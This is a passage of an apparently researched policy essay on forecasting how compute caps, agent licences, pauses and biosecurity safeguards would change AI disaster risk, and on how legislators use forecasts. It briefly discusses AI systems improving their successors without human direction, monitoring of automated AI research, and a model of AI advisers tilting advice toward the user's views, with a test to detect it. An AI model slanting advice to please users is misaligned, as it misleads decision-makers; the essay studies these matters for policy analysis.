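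The threshold may also change over time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It would have member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. A forecaster then has to predict how governments would change it, unless the question fixes it in advance.

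Which countries take part probably matters even more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. With a cap that starts in 2028 and a deadline of 2032, a US-only cap would therefore affect the most advanced AI for about an eighth of the period, and a cap covering both countries for about half. The estimates date from late 2025, and the gaps between countries may have changed since.

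Scher and colleagues believe the full agreement would probably prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it soon. They cite experts who put the unconditional chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, but their main text doesn't estimate the chance under the agreement.

They also argue that limiting computation isn't enough. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. A forecast for the whole agreement wouldn't apply to a version that dropped these unpopular research restrictions.

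#### What slower computing growth would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how a slowdown in spending, rather than a law, would affect AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

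Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training, and A measures how far better algorithms stretch that computation. E is the computation used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. The second equation makes algorithmic progress depend on experiments, with β allowing for ideas that get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Since time horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates, it follows that

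growth of time horizon = c × growth of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Its doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, and a tenfold increase takes nearly four years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated dates using OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative. They also released a web tool that converts any projection of computing power into a projection of time horizons, so a legislator's staff could enter the growth that a proposed cap would allow.

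The tool would work less well for a cap like the one in the treaty draft, because that cap limits individual training runs, while the model assumes that training and experiments grow together. We can estimate the difference from the paper's figures. Computing power grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Each therefore accounts for roughly half of the growth in time horizons. A law that froze the size of training runs but did not limit experiments would roughly halve that growth, while a law that froze both would make it gradually fall toward zero.

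In their treaty draft, Scher and colleagues extrapolate the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and conclude that governments must restrict research. But if Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments need ever more computing power, a limit on total computing power would by itself slow algorithmic progress. Both conclusions depend on how much human or AI researchers can achieve without more chips.

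Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more computing power. If one happened, a compute cap would have much less effect than the model predicts. Their experiment doesn't test this assumption. It compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training computation at similar rates in each. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their computation. This supports the first equation, though the researchers say the evidence for it isn't decisive.

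A company that runs short of money, unlike one facing a legal limit, has no reason to hide its data centres or move them abroad. Using the spending forecast to predict the effects of a cap therefore assumes perfect compliance.

The forecast also does not show how delay affects the risk of disaster. A four-year delay could move a disaster past the 2032 deadline without preventing it, so the legislator would also want a forecast for a much later date, perhaps 2045. That forecast would depend on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

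### Agent licences

The US bill closest to an agent licence is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would create a full licensing system for advanced AI models, in which independent organizations would verify the models and the government would have to approve them before release.

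This differs from an agent licence in two ways. It covers advanced models whether or not they act on their own, so a simple agent built on an older model might not need approval. It also applies to release, so a company could presumably build a powerful agent and use it internally. A question about MONITOR might be:

*If Congress enacts the MONITOR Act as announced on 3 December 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028, how likely is an AI system to cause at least 10,000 deaths in a single event before 1 January 2032?*

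The start date is invented, and the question would have to come with the bill's definition of an advanced model. A second version should replace the bill's enactment with the condition "If Congress passes no new AI law before 2032". The meaning of this condition is hard to specify, although it sounds simpler.

The White House already has an officially voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April 2026 amount to licensing in practice, even though the president's June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained about unpredictable decisions and unclear standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from Warner's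 office. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize the current approach, and they report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Suppose the risk of disaster by 2032 is 5% with no review, 4% with the present informal review and 3.5% under MONITOR. The bill then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points compared with no review, but by only half a point compared with present practice. If there is an even chance that a president abandons the informal review right away, the risk without a new law is 4.5% and the bill lowers it by one point. A forecaster therefore has to predict executive policy to estimate the bill's effect, and much of MONITOR's benefit could come from making the review harder to abandon.

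Rival bills would change other parts of the question. On 4 December 2026, none of the three main proposals was law.

| Proposal | Status | Main controls | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, just announced | Approval before release | Independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill led by a Democrat | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
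| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Binding safety standards, power to block models, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. If the most likely disaster involves an unreleased model, this difference might matter more than anything else in the table. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could change companies' behaviour even if evaluators never blocked a model.

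Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, the main rules would apply from about the end of 2028, only three years before the 2032 deadline. A disaster in early 2028 would count against the law even though most of its provisions would not yet be in force.

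Different versions of a bill can share a name, so a forecast has to specify which version it covers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act earlier in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* gives the bill's purpose as federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. A forecast for the original could be badly wrong about the revision. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and they could change the text again then.

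None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so each bill's effects could depend on what California or New York did. The person asking could specify those states' laws or let the forecaster average over the possibilities.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, referring to its powers. They don't estimate how much any of them would reduce the risk of a disaster.

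### Pauses

Proposals for a pause differ in what they would stop. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that California lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A federal bill described in Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which could mean a slowdown or, in effect, a ban on fully automated AI research.

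A forecaster would need to know what counts as self-improving. AI systems already help people write software, so a broad definition could stop ordinary programming at AI companies and a narrow one might stop nothing. One usable question would be:

*If California prohibits AI systems from developing their successors without human direction from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2029, how likely is the disaster before 2032, and how likely is it before 2040?*

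The comparison would be the same two dates without the moratorium. The law would apply only to activity in California, so a worldwide moratorium would need a separate question.

Companies and governments would also need a way to tell whether anyone was breaking the rule. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. This tracking would give forecasters a measurable outcome and a record from before any pause, though it wouldn't stop anything itself. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

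#### Would capability jump afterwards?

The main dispute about a temporary pause is whether AI progress would jump when it ended. Companies might keep buying chips and inventing better methods during the pause, then use them all in one very large training run. People would then have missed years of gradual change in which they could have learned from less dangerous systems.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Suppose a two-year pause begins when the best models can handle tasks that take a person 10 hours. The results below use the growth rates from Whitfill and colleagues and assume that computing power and algorithms contribute equally.

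| What happens during the two years | Time horizon soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| No pause | 108 hours |
| Only large training runs stop, while chips and algorithms keep improving at the old rate | 108 hours |
| Algorithms keep improving, but computing power for training doesn't grow | About 33 hours |
| Nothing improves | 10 hours |

In the second row, the pause prevents new models for two years, and then capability increases almost elevenfold in the time it takes to train one model. In the third row, the jump is much smaller. In the last row, there is no jump, and developers resume two years behind where they would have been.

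Whitfill and colleagues' account of progress supports the lower rows if the pause also limits experiments, because researchers would then have less to improve algorithms with. If researchers can make progress mainly by thinking, or AI systems can do it for them, more ideas would accumulate during the pause. How well a compute cap works depends on the same question, so a legislator who was confident about one forecast and doubtful about the other would need a good reason for the difference.

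Scher and colleagues try to prevent a jump by monitoring chips and restricting research throughout the halt. They let existing chips stay in use so that people can keep using current AI models, but they acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then advance quickly. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country could need a decade or more to rebuild them. The jump would then probably be smaller, but the economic cost would be far higher.

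Sudden jumps can also happen without a pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A forecast for the pause should estimate how much the pause adds to the chance of a sudden jump, since that chance isn't zero under any option.

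A jump also isn't necessarily worse than gradual growth to the same level. Two extra years might be enough for researchers to learn to control stronger systems, or nearly useless if they can learn this only by studying those systems. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might also be too short. They don't give a probability for either possibility.

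Whether a pause has a fixed end date affects the forecast as much as its length does. Their agreement would last until conditions were safe, which might require a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and could take decades. A fixed two-year pause might end before anyone was ready, while an open-ended one might end when a government left the treaty or built a system in secret. The researchers note that leaders could eventually have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and ending the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves. A forecast for an open-ended pause would have to include the chance that it collapses and what would happen next.

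### A panel on AI and biological weapons

Forecasters have come closest to the legislator's question in a study of AI-enabled biological risk, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

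The institute also asked how the estimate would change under 13 assumptions about AI capabilities, such as language models matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. For two further scenarios, the panel assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and estimated the risk with and without certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
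|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The AI safeguards were measures against jailbreaking and a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and modify them. The screening rule would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies to check their customers and orders. With both in place, the estimate fell by 0.85 percentage points, about 89% of the increase that AI had caused. The generalists gave similar answers on AI capabilities.

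A legislator could use these numbers more easily than a single figure for biological risk. They compare policies at the same level of AI capability, which removes much of the bias in observational forecasts. Some bias could remain, because the institute describes the risk as "conditional on" the safeguards, which could mean either an observational or an intervention forecast. A future panel could avoid this ambiguity by telling its members to assume that governments had adopted the rules for unrelated reasons.

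The 0.4% figure also applies to both sets of safeguards together. A legislator who could pass only the screening rule would need a separate figure for it, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the two separate effects. If measures against jailbreaking already stopped most attackers, screening would have fewer left to catch. The wording also covers major economies, so a law in one country would need its own estimate.

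#### How the panel's assumptions fared

Most of the panel expected AI to match the virology team only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Taken literally, the panel's answers would now imply a risk closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the results can't show whether anyone changed their mind, but the virology test result seems to have alarmed forecasters less than the first panel's answers suggested it would.

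The survey accompanied a randomized trial that may help explain this. An organization called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models.

| Group | Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

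The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. So the first panel underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, and the second overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. No single correction would fix both errors. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%, but the groups were too small for firm comparisons.

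When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that half the novices with language models succeeded in a future trial, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 1.3%. The first panel's estimate was 1.25%, assuming that half of non-experts could make influenza. So the two panels roughly agreed about the danger of practical laboratory skill, and the uncertainty is more about whether AI will provide it. Repeating the trial would therefore give legislators a more informative early indicator than test scores.

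### Disagreement and the size of the effect

Medians don't show how much forecasters disagree. In the later panel, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. That gap of about one percentage point is slightly larger than the 0.85 points by which the safeguards reduced the first panel's median.

People who disagree about the level of risk may still agree about what would reduce it, so a wide spread in their estimates doesn't make the safeguards' estimated effect meaningless. The first panel's median risk estimate was 68% lower with the safeguards. If the forecasters at the two quartiles both lowered their own estimates by 68%, one would expect a reduction of 0.0034 percentage points and the other 0.68 percentage points, but both would favour the safeguards if the safeguards were free.

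*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate what would happen if AI let many more science graduates make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. At the same number of deaths per percentage point, safeguards that cut the yearly chance by 0.0034 points would save about 50 lives a year, while a cut of 0.68 points would save about 9,600. An expensive screening system might be worth having in the second case but not in the first, so forecasters who expect different reductions might disagree about whether to adopt one.

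The difference between two medians can also misrepresent what the panel thinks a policy would do. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the institute's.

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0 |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.20% | 0.05 |
| Expert C | 6.00% | 0.40% | 5.60 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.05 |

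The experts' median risk estimate falls by 0.85 points with the safeguards, but only one expert thinks the safeguards reduce risk much. The median of the experts' individual reductions is 0.05 points. A panel for legislators should therefore calculate each member's reduction first and then publish the whole range.

Discussion and new evidence can narrow that range. Three months after the first survey, 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, nine raised them and 30 did not change them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed notably. Because the forecasters saw the evidence and the other forecasts together, it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from learning and how much from moving toward the group.

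Legislators considering compute caps can see that experts disagree, but they have no comparable estimate of what a cap would do. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Like the adviser's 5%, these estimates aren't conditional on any policy.

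## Studies of how legislators use forecasts

A legislator voting on a compute cap has to weigh its cost against the harm it would prevent. In the earlier example, the cap lowers the risk of disaster from 7.4% to 3.7%. If L is the loss from a disaster and C is the cost of the cap, the cap is worth passing when

(0.074 − 0.037) × L > C

so she should vote for it if 3.7% of the loss exceeds the cost. For a loss of $1 trillion, that means any cost below $37 billion. The unconditional 4.9% is no use here, since it would be the same if the cap did nothing.

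We can also calculate what the forecasts are worth. Suppose the legislator thinks it equally likely that the cap halves the risk and that it does nothing, and her vote decides the matter. She expects the cap to prevent $18.5 billion of loss on average, so if it costs $25 billion, she votes against it. With a reliable pair of intervention forecasts, she would learn half the time that the cap works, and would pass it for a net gain of $12 billion. The forecasts are therefore worth $6 billion on average before she sees them. If the cap cost $40 billion, they would be worth nothing for this vote, because she would reject the cap either way.

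A single figure is more useful before anyone has drafted a law. A new law is then unlikely to pass soon, so the unconditional forecast is close to the risk with no new law, which is the most risk any law could remove. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, a 5% risk could justify spending up to $50 billion on prevention, and a 0.005% risk no more than $50 million. A legislature can use this spending limit to decide whether the subject deserves hearings.

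Bengio uses a single figure in roughly this way. He told Wiblin that he finds even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong unacceptable, and gave this as a reason to explore every promising approach to safety. A legislator could not use that threshold to decide how to vote in the cap example, because both options leave a risk above 1%.

A 2007 report found that Black people in Iowa were 13 times more likely than white people to be in prison, the widest gap in the United States. The ratio didn't show which laws to change. According to the Associated Press article *1st racial-impact law seen as having modest effect in Iowa*, lawmakers responded by requiring analysts to estimate the racial effects of any bill that would create a crime or toughen a penalty. But they were responding to a measured disparity, and legislators may find it easier to dismiss a forecast of a disaster that has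 never happened.

### Experiments with mayors and government staff

Most experiments on how policymakers use evidence have studied officials who aren't legislators. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. The participants were mostly mayors, who are elected but hold executive power, so they can often adopt a policy without a legislative vote.

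In the first experiment, 764 officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their town. They could then trade lottery tickets, which offered a chance to win a trip to the United States, for the results of a real trial. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates closer to the trial's findings, and did so more when the study was larger, though probably less than they should have according to statistical theory. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

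The second experiment measured whether mayors adopted a policy after hearing evidence for it. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised it by about 4 points. The researchers acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. It is also much harder to persuade someone to support a compute cap than reminder letters, which are cheap and simple and do little harm to a mayor who is wrong about them.

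*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examines how people combine new evidence with their existing beliefs. The survey, which didn't target legislators, drew its 400 participants mainly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government programme officers and similar staff, and the rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies and development banks.

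The standard rule for combining an old estimate with a new result is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = v² / (v² + s²)

where v is the standard deviation of the old estimate and s is that of the new result. Suppose a legislator expects a cap to cut the risk by 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and then reads a forecast of 3.7 points. If the forecast's standard deviation is 0.5 points, k is 0.8 and her new estimate should be 3.2. If it is 2 points, k is only 0.2 and her estimate should be 1.5. For a cap that costs 2% of the loss from a disaster, she should vote yes in the first case and no in the second.

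Vivalt and Coville asked participants what they expected from a hypothetical school-attendance programme, showed them study results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then asked again. The results came with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. Participants didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their expectations more after good news than after bad. Together, these two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and they made people's 95% ranges 31% too narrow. Government staff were no more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes.

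This kind of optimism could favour whichever law had been studied most, even if the studies disagreed. An agent licence would produce more trials than a worldwide pause, so officials could overrate licences just because more evidence about them kept arriving.

#### Showing options side by side

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested a format close to the one proposed for a Scientist AI's forecasts. Their participants were 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each participant read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and stated the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they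 changed the final outcome or only an intermediate one.

The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). When two similar programmes appeared on the same screen, the elasticity rose to 0.59, and they valued ten times the impact almost four times as much. A calculator that converted total cost into yearly cost per person raised the elasticity to 0.53, although it added no new information. Some of the remaining insensitivity may be reasonable, since officials can value a programme for reasons other than its size.

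Toma and Bell provide the best experimental evidence that seeing separate forecasts together would help legislators more than seeing them one at a time. However, they paired similar programmes, and a cap and a pause may be harder to compare. Legislative staff could also use the calculator. A $25 billion cap that removes 3.7 percentage points of risk costs about $6.8 billion per point, which a member could compare directly with a licence's cost per point.

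Local officials in a newer experiment gave a lot of attention to the size of an effect and very little to where the number came from. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US city and county employees pairs of invented programme evaluations. Only 2.5% of the employees were elected, and fewer than 1% of the people contacted took part.

| Change in the evaluation | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
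|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

Participants also rated studies with large effects as more rigorous, even when the method was the same. If legislators react the same way, a predictor that exaggerates every effect could seem more trustworthy than an accurate one.

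Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. "The cap halves the risk" is true whether the risk falls from 7.4% to 3.7% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. A published forecast should therefore include the risk both with and without the regulation.

### Estimates in legislatures

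*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), by the political scientists Adam Zelizer, Patricia Kirkland and Elizabeth Dorssom, compared legislators with a large sample of the public on how much they knew about the budget effects of proposals and how much they learned from expert research. Legislators' initial beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they learned about as well as the public. Expert research made their beliefs more accurate and brought their policy positions more into line with those beliefs.

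By the time of a vote, though, legislators seemed to rely on accurate beliefs. The members had no special skill, so the researchers credit legislative institutions and procedures. A predictor's forecasts would therefore probably help more if they came through committees and staff, as budget estimates do, than if members had to find and interpret them alone.

Legislators also learn from one another. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research by Christian Fong on members of Congress who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. The Niskanen Center also describes a field experiment by Zelizer in which legislators who received briefings changed their behaviour, as did their office mates. A forecast, or a misreading of it, could therefore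 influence legislators who never read the forecast themselves.

Official estimates affect bills long before the vote. Bressman and Gluck, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014), surveyed 137 congressional drafters, several of whom described rewriting bills to reach a target CBO estimate, or "score". "In tax and spending programs you live and die by the score," said one, who described how staff send CBO draft after draft. These staff are searching over draft laws by hand, and if they used a predictor, their search would exploit its errors in the same way as the automated search described earlier.

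The score also affects how drafters write. One said he avoided catch-all terms at the end of a list because they raised the estimated cost. Drafters of an AI law could do the same to get a better forecast. If a broad ban on "similar methods" made the cap look expensive, they might list the banned training methods one by one, and developers could switch to a method that wasn't on the list.

*Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) reports that members of Congress often refuse to vote until they have seen a score. They trust the scorekeepers mainly for their neutrality, since nobody expects the estimates to be exactly right. For example, CBO put the cost of a universal preschool plan at $109 billion over ten years without knowing which states would join or how many parents would enrol their children. A Scientist AI would offer legislators the same kind of neutrality, so demand for it may not depend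 much on proof of its accuracy. That would make adoption easier, but legislators could also end up relying on bad forecasts.

Legislators can still ignore a score. In June 2025, CBO estimated that the One Big Beautiful Bill would add $2.4 trillion to the deficit over ten years. According to *Checking the scorekeepers*, opponents used the estimate to call for the bill's defeat, while many Republicans dismissed the estimate because they distrusted the scorers. Congress passed the bill a month later.

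Iowa's racial-impact statements give rough evidence of how estimates relate to whether ordinary bills pass. The Associated Press reviewed 61 of them in 2015. Of 26 bills that analysts expected to affect minorities disproportionately, 6 became law (23%), compared with 14 of the 35 others (40%). Chance could explain a gap this large among so few bills, and the harsher bills may have failed for other reasons, such as cost. A clearer example is a bill to extend an existing crime to people who resist jail guards, which had wide support but died in committee after analysts warned that about 35% of offenders would probably be minorities. The senior analyst admitted that her staff were sometimes "kind of guessing" by extrapolating from similar offences. At least eight more states have since adopted such statements, according to Axios' *How racial impact statements improved Iowa prison rates* (2024).

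### Advice that comes from an AI

None of those estimates came from an AI, and there is little evidence on how legislators would treat one that did. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) studied chatbot use, mainly in the German and Swiss governments. Marsh concentrated on government officials partly because information about politicians and their advisers is harder to obtain, according to AlgorithmWatch, which published the study. The study combines existing research and transparency requests with small experiments on language models, so it doesn't measure how much officials trust a forecast.

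Officials may trust AI advice selectively. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. A legislator might likewise accept a forecast that supports her party's position on a cap and find reasons to doubt one that doesn't.

An AI that adapts its advice to the person asking can tilt that advice politically. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. In their model, better-informed people receive less tilted advice, and the tilt does most damage when someone's preferences and beliefs point in different directions, as they might for a member who wants strict AI laws but doubts that a particular cap would work. They also show how to detect the tilt by varying the preferences and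 beliefs that a user reports. A legislature could ask a predictor the same question about a cap twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and any difference between the forecasts would be evidence of tilt.

Labelling a forecast as AI-generated probably wouldn't make readers more careful. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans who read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points, regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Legislators might be more sceptical than these members of the public, though *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* gives little reason to expect it.

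### Objections to forecasts for each option

Legislators who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how to vote. Suppose a cap costs $100 billion. A member who puts the loss from a disaster at $1 trillion should oppose it, because 3.7% of that is only $37 billion. A colleague who counts the interests of future generations and puts the loss at $100 trillion should support it. The forecast can't settle their dispute, but it shows them that they disagree about the size of the loss, not about how AI companies would react.

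Some politicians object that a forecasting model already contains value judgements. The Dutch economic forecasting agency, CPB, has estimated the effects of parties' election manifestos since 1986, one of the longest-running examples of side-by-side policy forecasts. In 2023 it analysed only eight manifestos. According to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023), a growing number of parties decline to take part because they consider its models "neo liberal" and too focused on money. One that declined, the far-right PVV, went on to win the most seats. CPB (2023) says its calculations cover just one aspect of the choice and are not voting advice. Five parties also asked the Dutch environmental agency to assess other effects of their plans. A legislature could similarly ask a predictor about medical research, wages and privacy as well as disasters,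 although a party that distrusted the predictor might still refuse to submit its bill.

#### Who words the question

Whoever chooses the outcome and the deadline can favour one law without changing the predictor. Sarin argues that Congress's usual ten-year window makes spending on children look like pure cost, because the children won't be earning before it ends. Erasmus Magazine's *New CPB analysis a step forward for education and research* (2025) describes the same complaint about Dutch estimates of education and science spending. Similarly, a law that funded slow but valuable safety research would look useless if the deadline were 2032.

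The choice of which outcome to forecast matters as much. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks people using AI to seize and keep power is probably more likely than losing control of AI. A question about a single event that kills 10,000 people would mostly miss that danger. A licensing law that let only two companies control advanced AI might get a favorable forecast on that question while making a dictatorship more likely.

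One remedy is to let supporters and opponents of a bill each add questions before anyone sees the answers. A forecast can also go out of date when a bill changes. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Evaluating Whether Fiscal Notes Include Accurate and Reasonable Estimates* found that most inaccuracies in the state's cost estimates came from changes to the bills after analysts submitted their figures. This problem should be easier to fix than the choice of outcome, because a predictor could quickly forecast the effects of each amended version.

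#### Citing the convenient number

More questions also give politicians more answers to choose from. In October 2025, the Dutch party leader Frans Timmermans attacked a rival's manifesto on television because CPB expected it to push 150,000 people into poverty and his own party's to lift 170,000 out. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, points out that ordinary readers would struggle to follow the report behind these figures, which ran to more than 300 pages. According to Erasmus Magazine, the exercise had become a contest over which party "wins", and parties seemed to submit plans with this in mind.

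American politicians also use forecasts against bills they oppose. The Conversation's *Congress is waiting on the CBO for its Build Back Better report* describes how Republicans used Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures against President Clinton's health plan and Democrats used them against Republican tax cuts. Sick Note's *Phil Rocco on the Democrats' trick handcuffs* describes a bill to let Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. CBO forecast that the bill would produce large savings and lead to about eight fewer new drugs. Conservative Democrats who opposed the bill ignored the savings and cited the reduction in new drugs.

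But both numbers were public, so the bill's supporters could respond. If there is only one overall figure for AI risk, politicians can't single out one option's forecast, but they can cite the figure in support of any law, and nobody can use it to show that the law wouldn't help. A fixed summary page listing every option and outcome would make omissions easier to spot. Secrecy and control over the estimate are more serious problems. *The Stealthy Way State Politicians Kill Bills*, a 2026 commentary, argues that opponents regularly kill state bills with inflated cost estimates before any proper debate. Giving both parties access to the same predictor would make this tactic harder to use.

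#### Ranges that nobody reads

Legislators will probably pay little attention to wide ranges, given how officials treated margins of error in the experiments. But a legislator needs the range to decide how much to trust the forecast over other evidence, and whether to wait for a better one. If she simply accepts the average forecast, she can use the formula at the start without the range.

The way a forecast is presented can help legislators use it. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, and that adding the range containing the middle half of results made them more responsive to new information. A forecast about an unprecedented law has no sample size, but staff could convert its range into the chance that the law is worth its cost. If the forecast reduction is 3.7 points with a standard deviation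 of 2, and the cap costs 2.5% of the loss, that chance is about 73%. This assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the standard deviation is reliable, and the second assumption is doubtful for a pause.

#### Who is responsible

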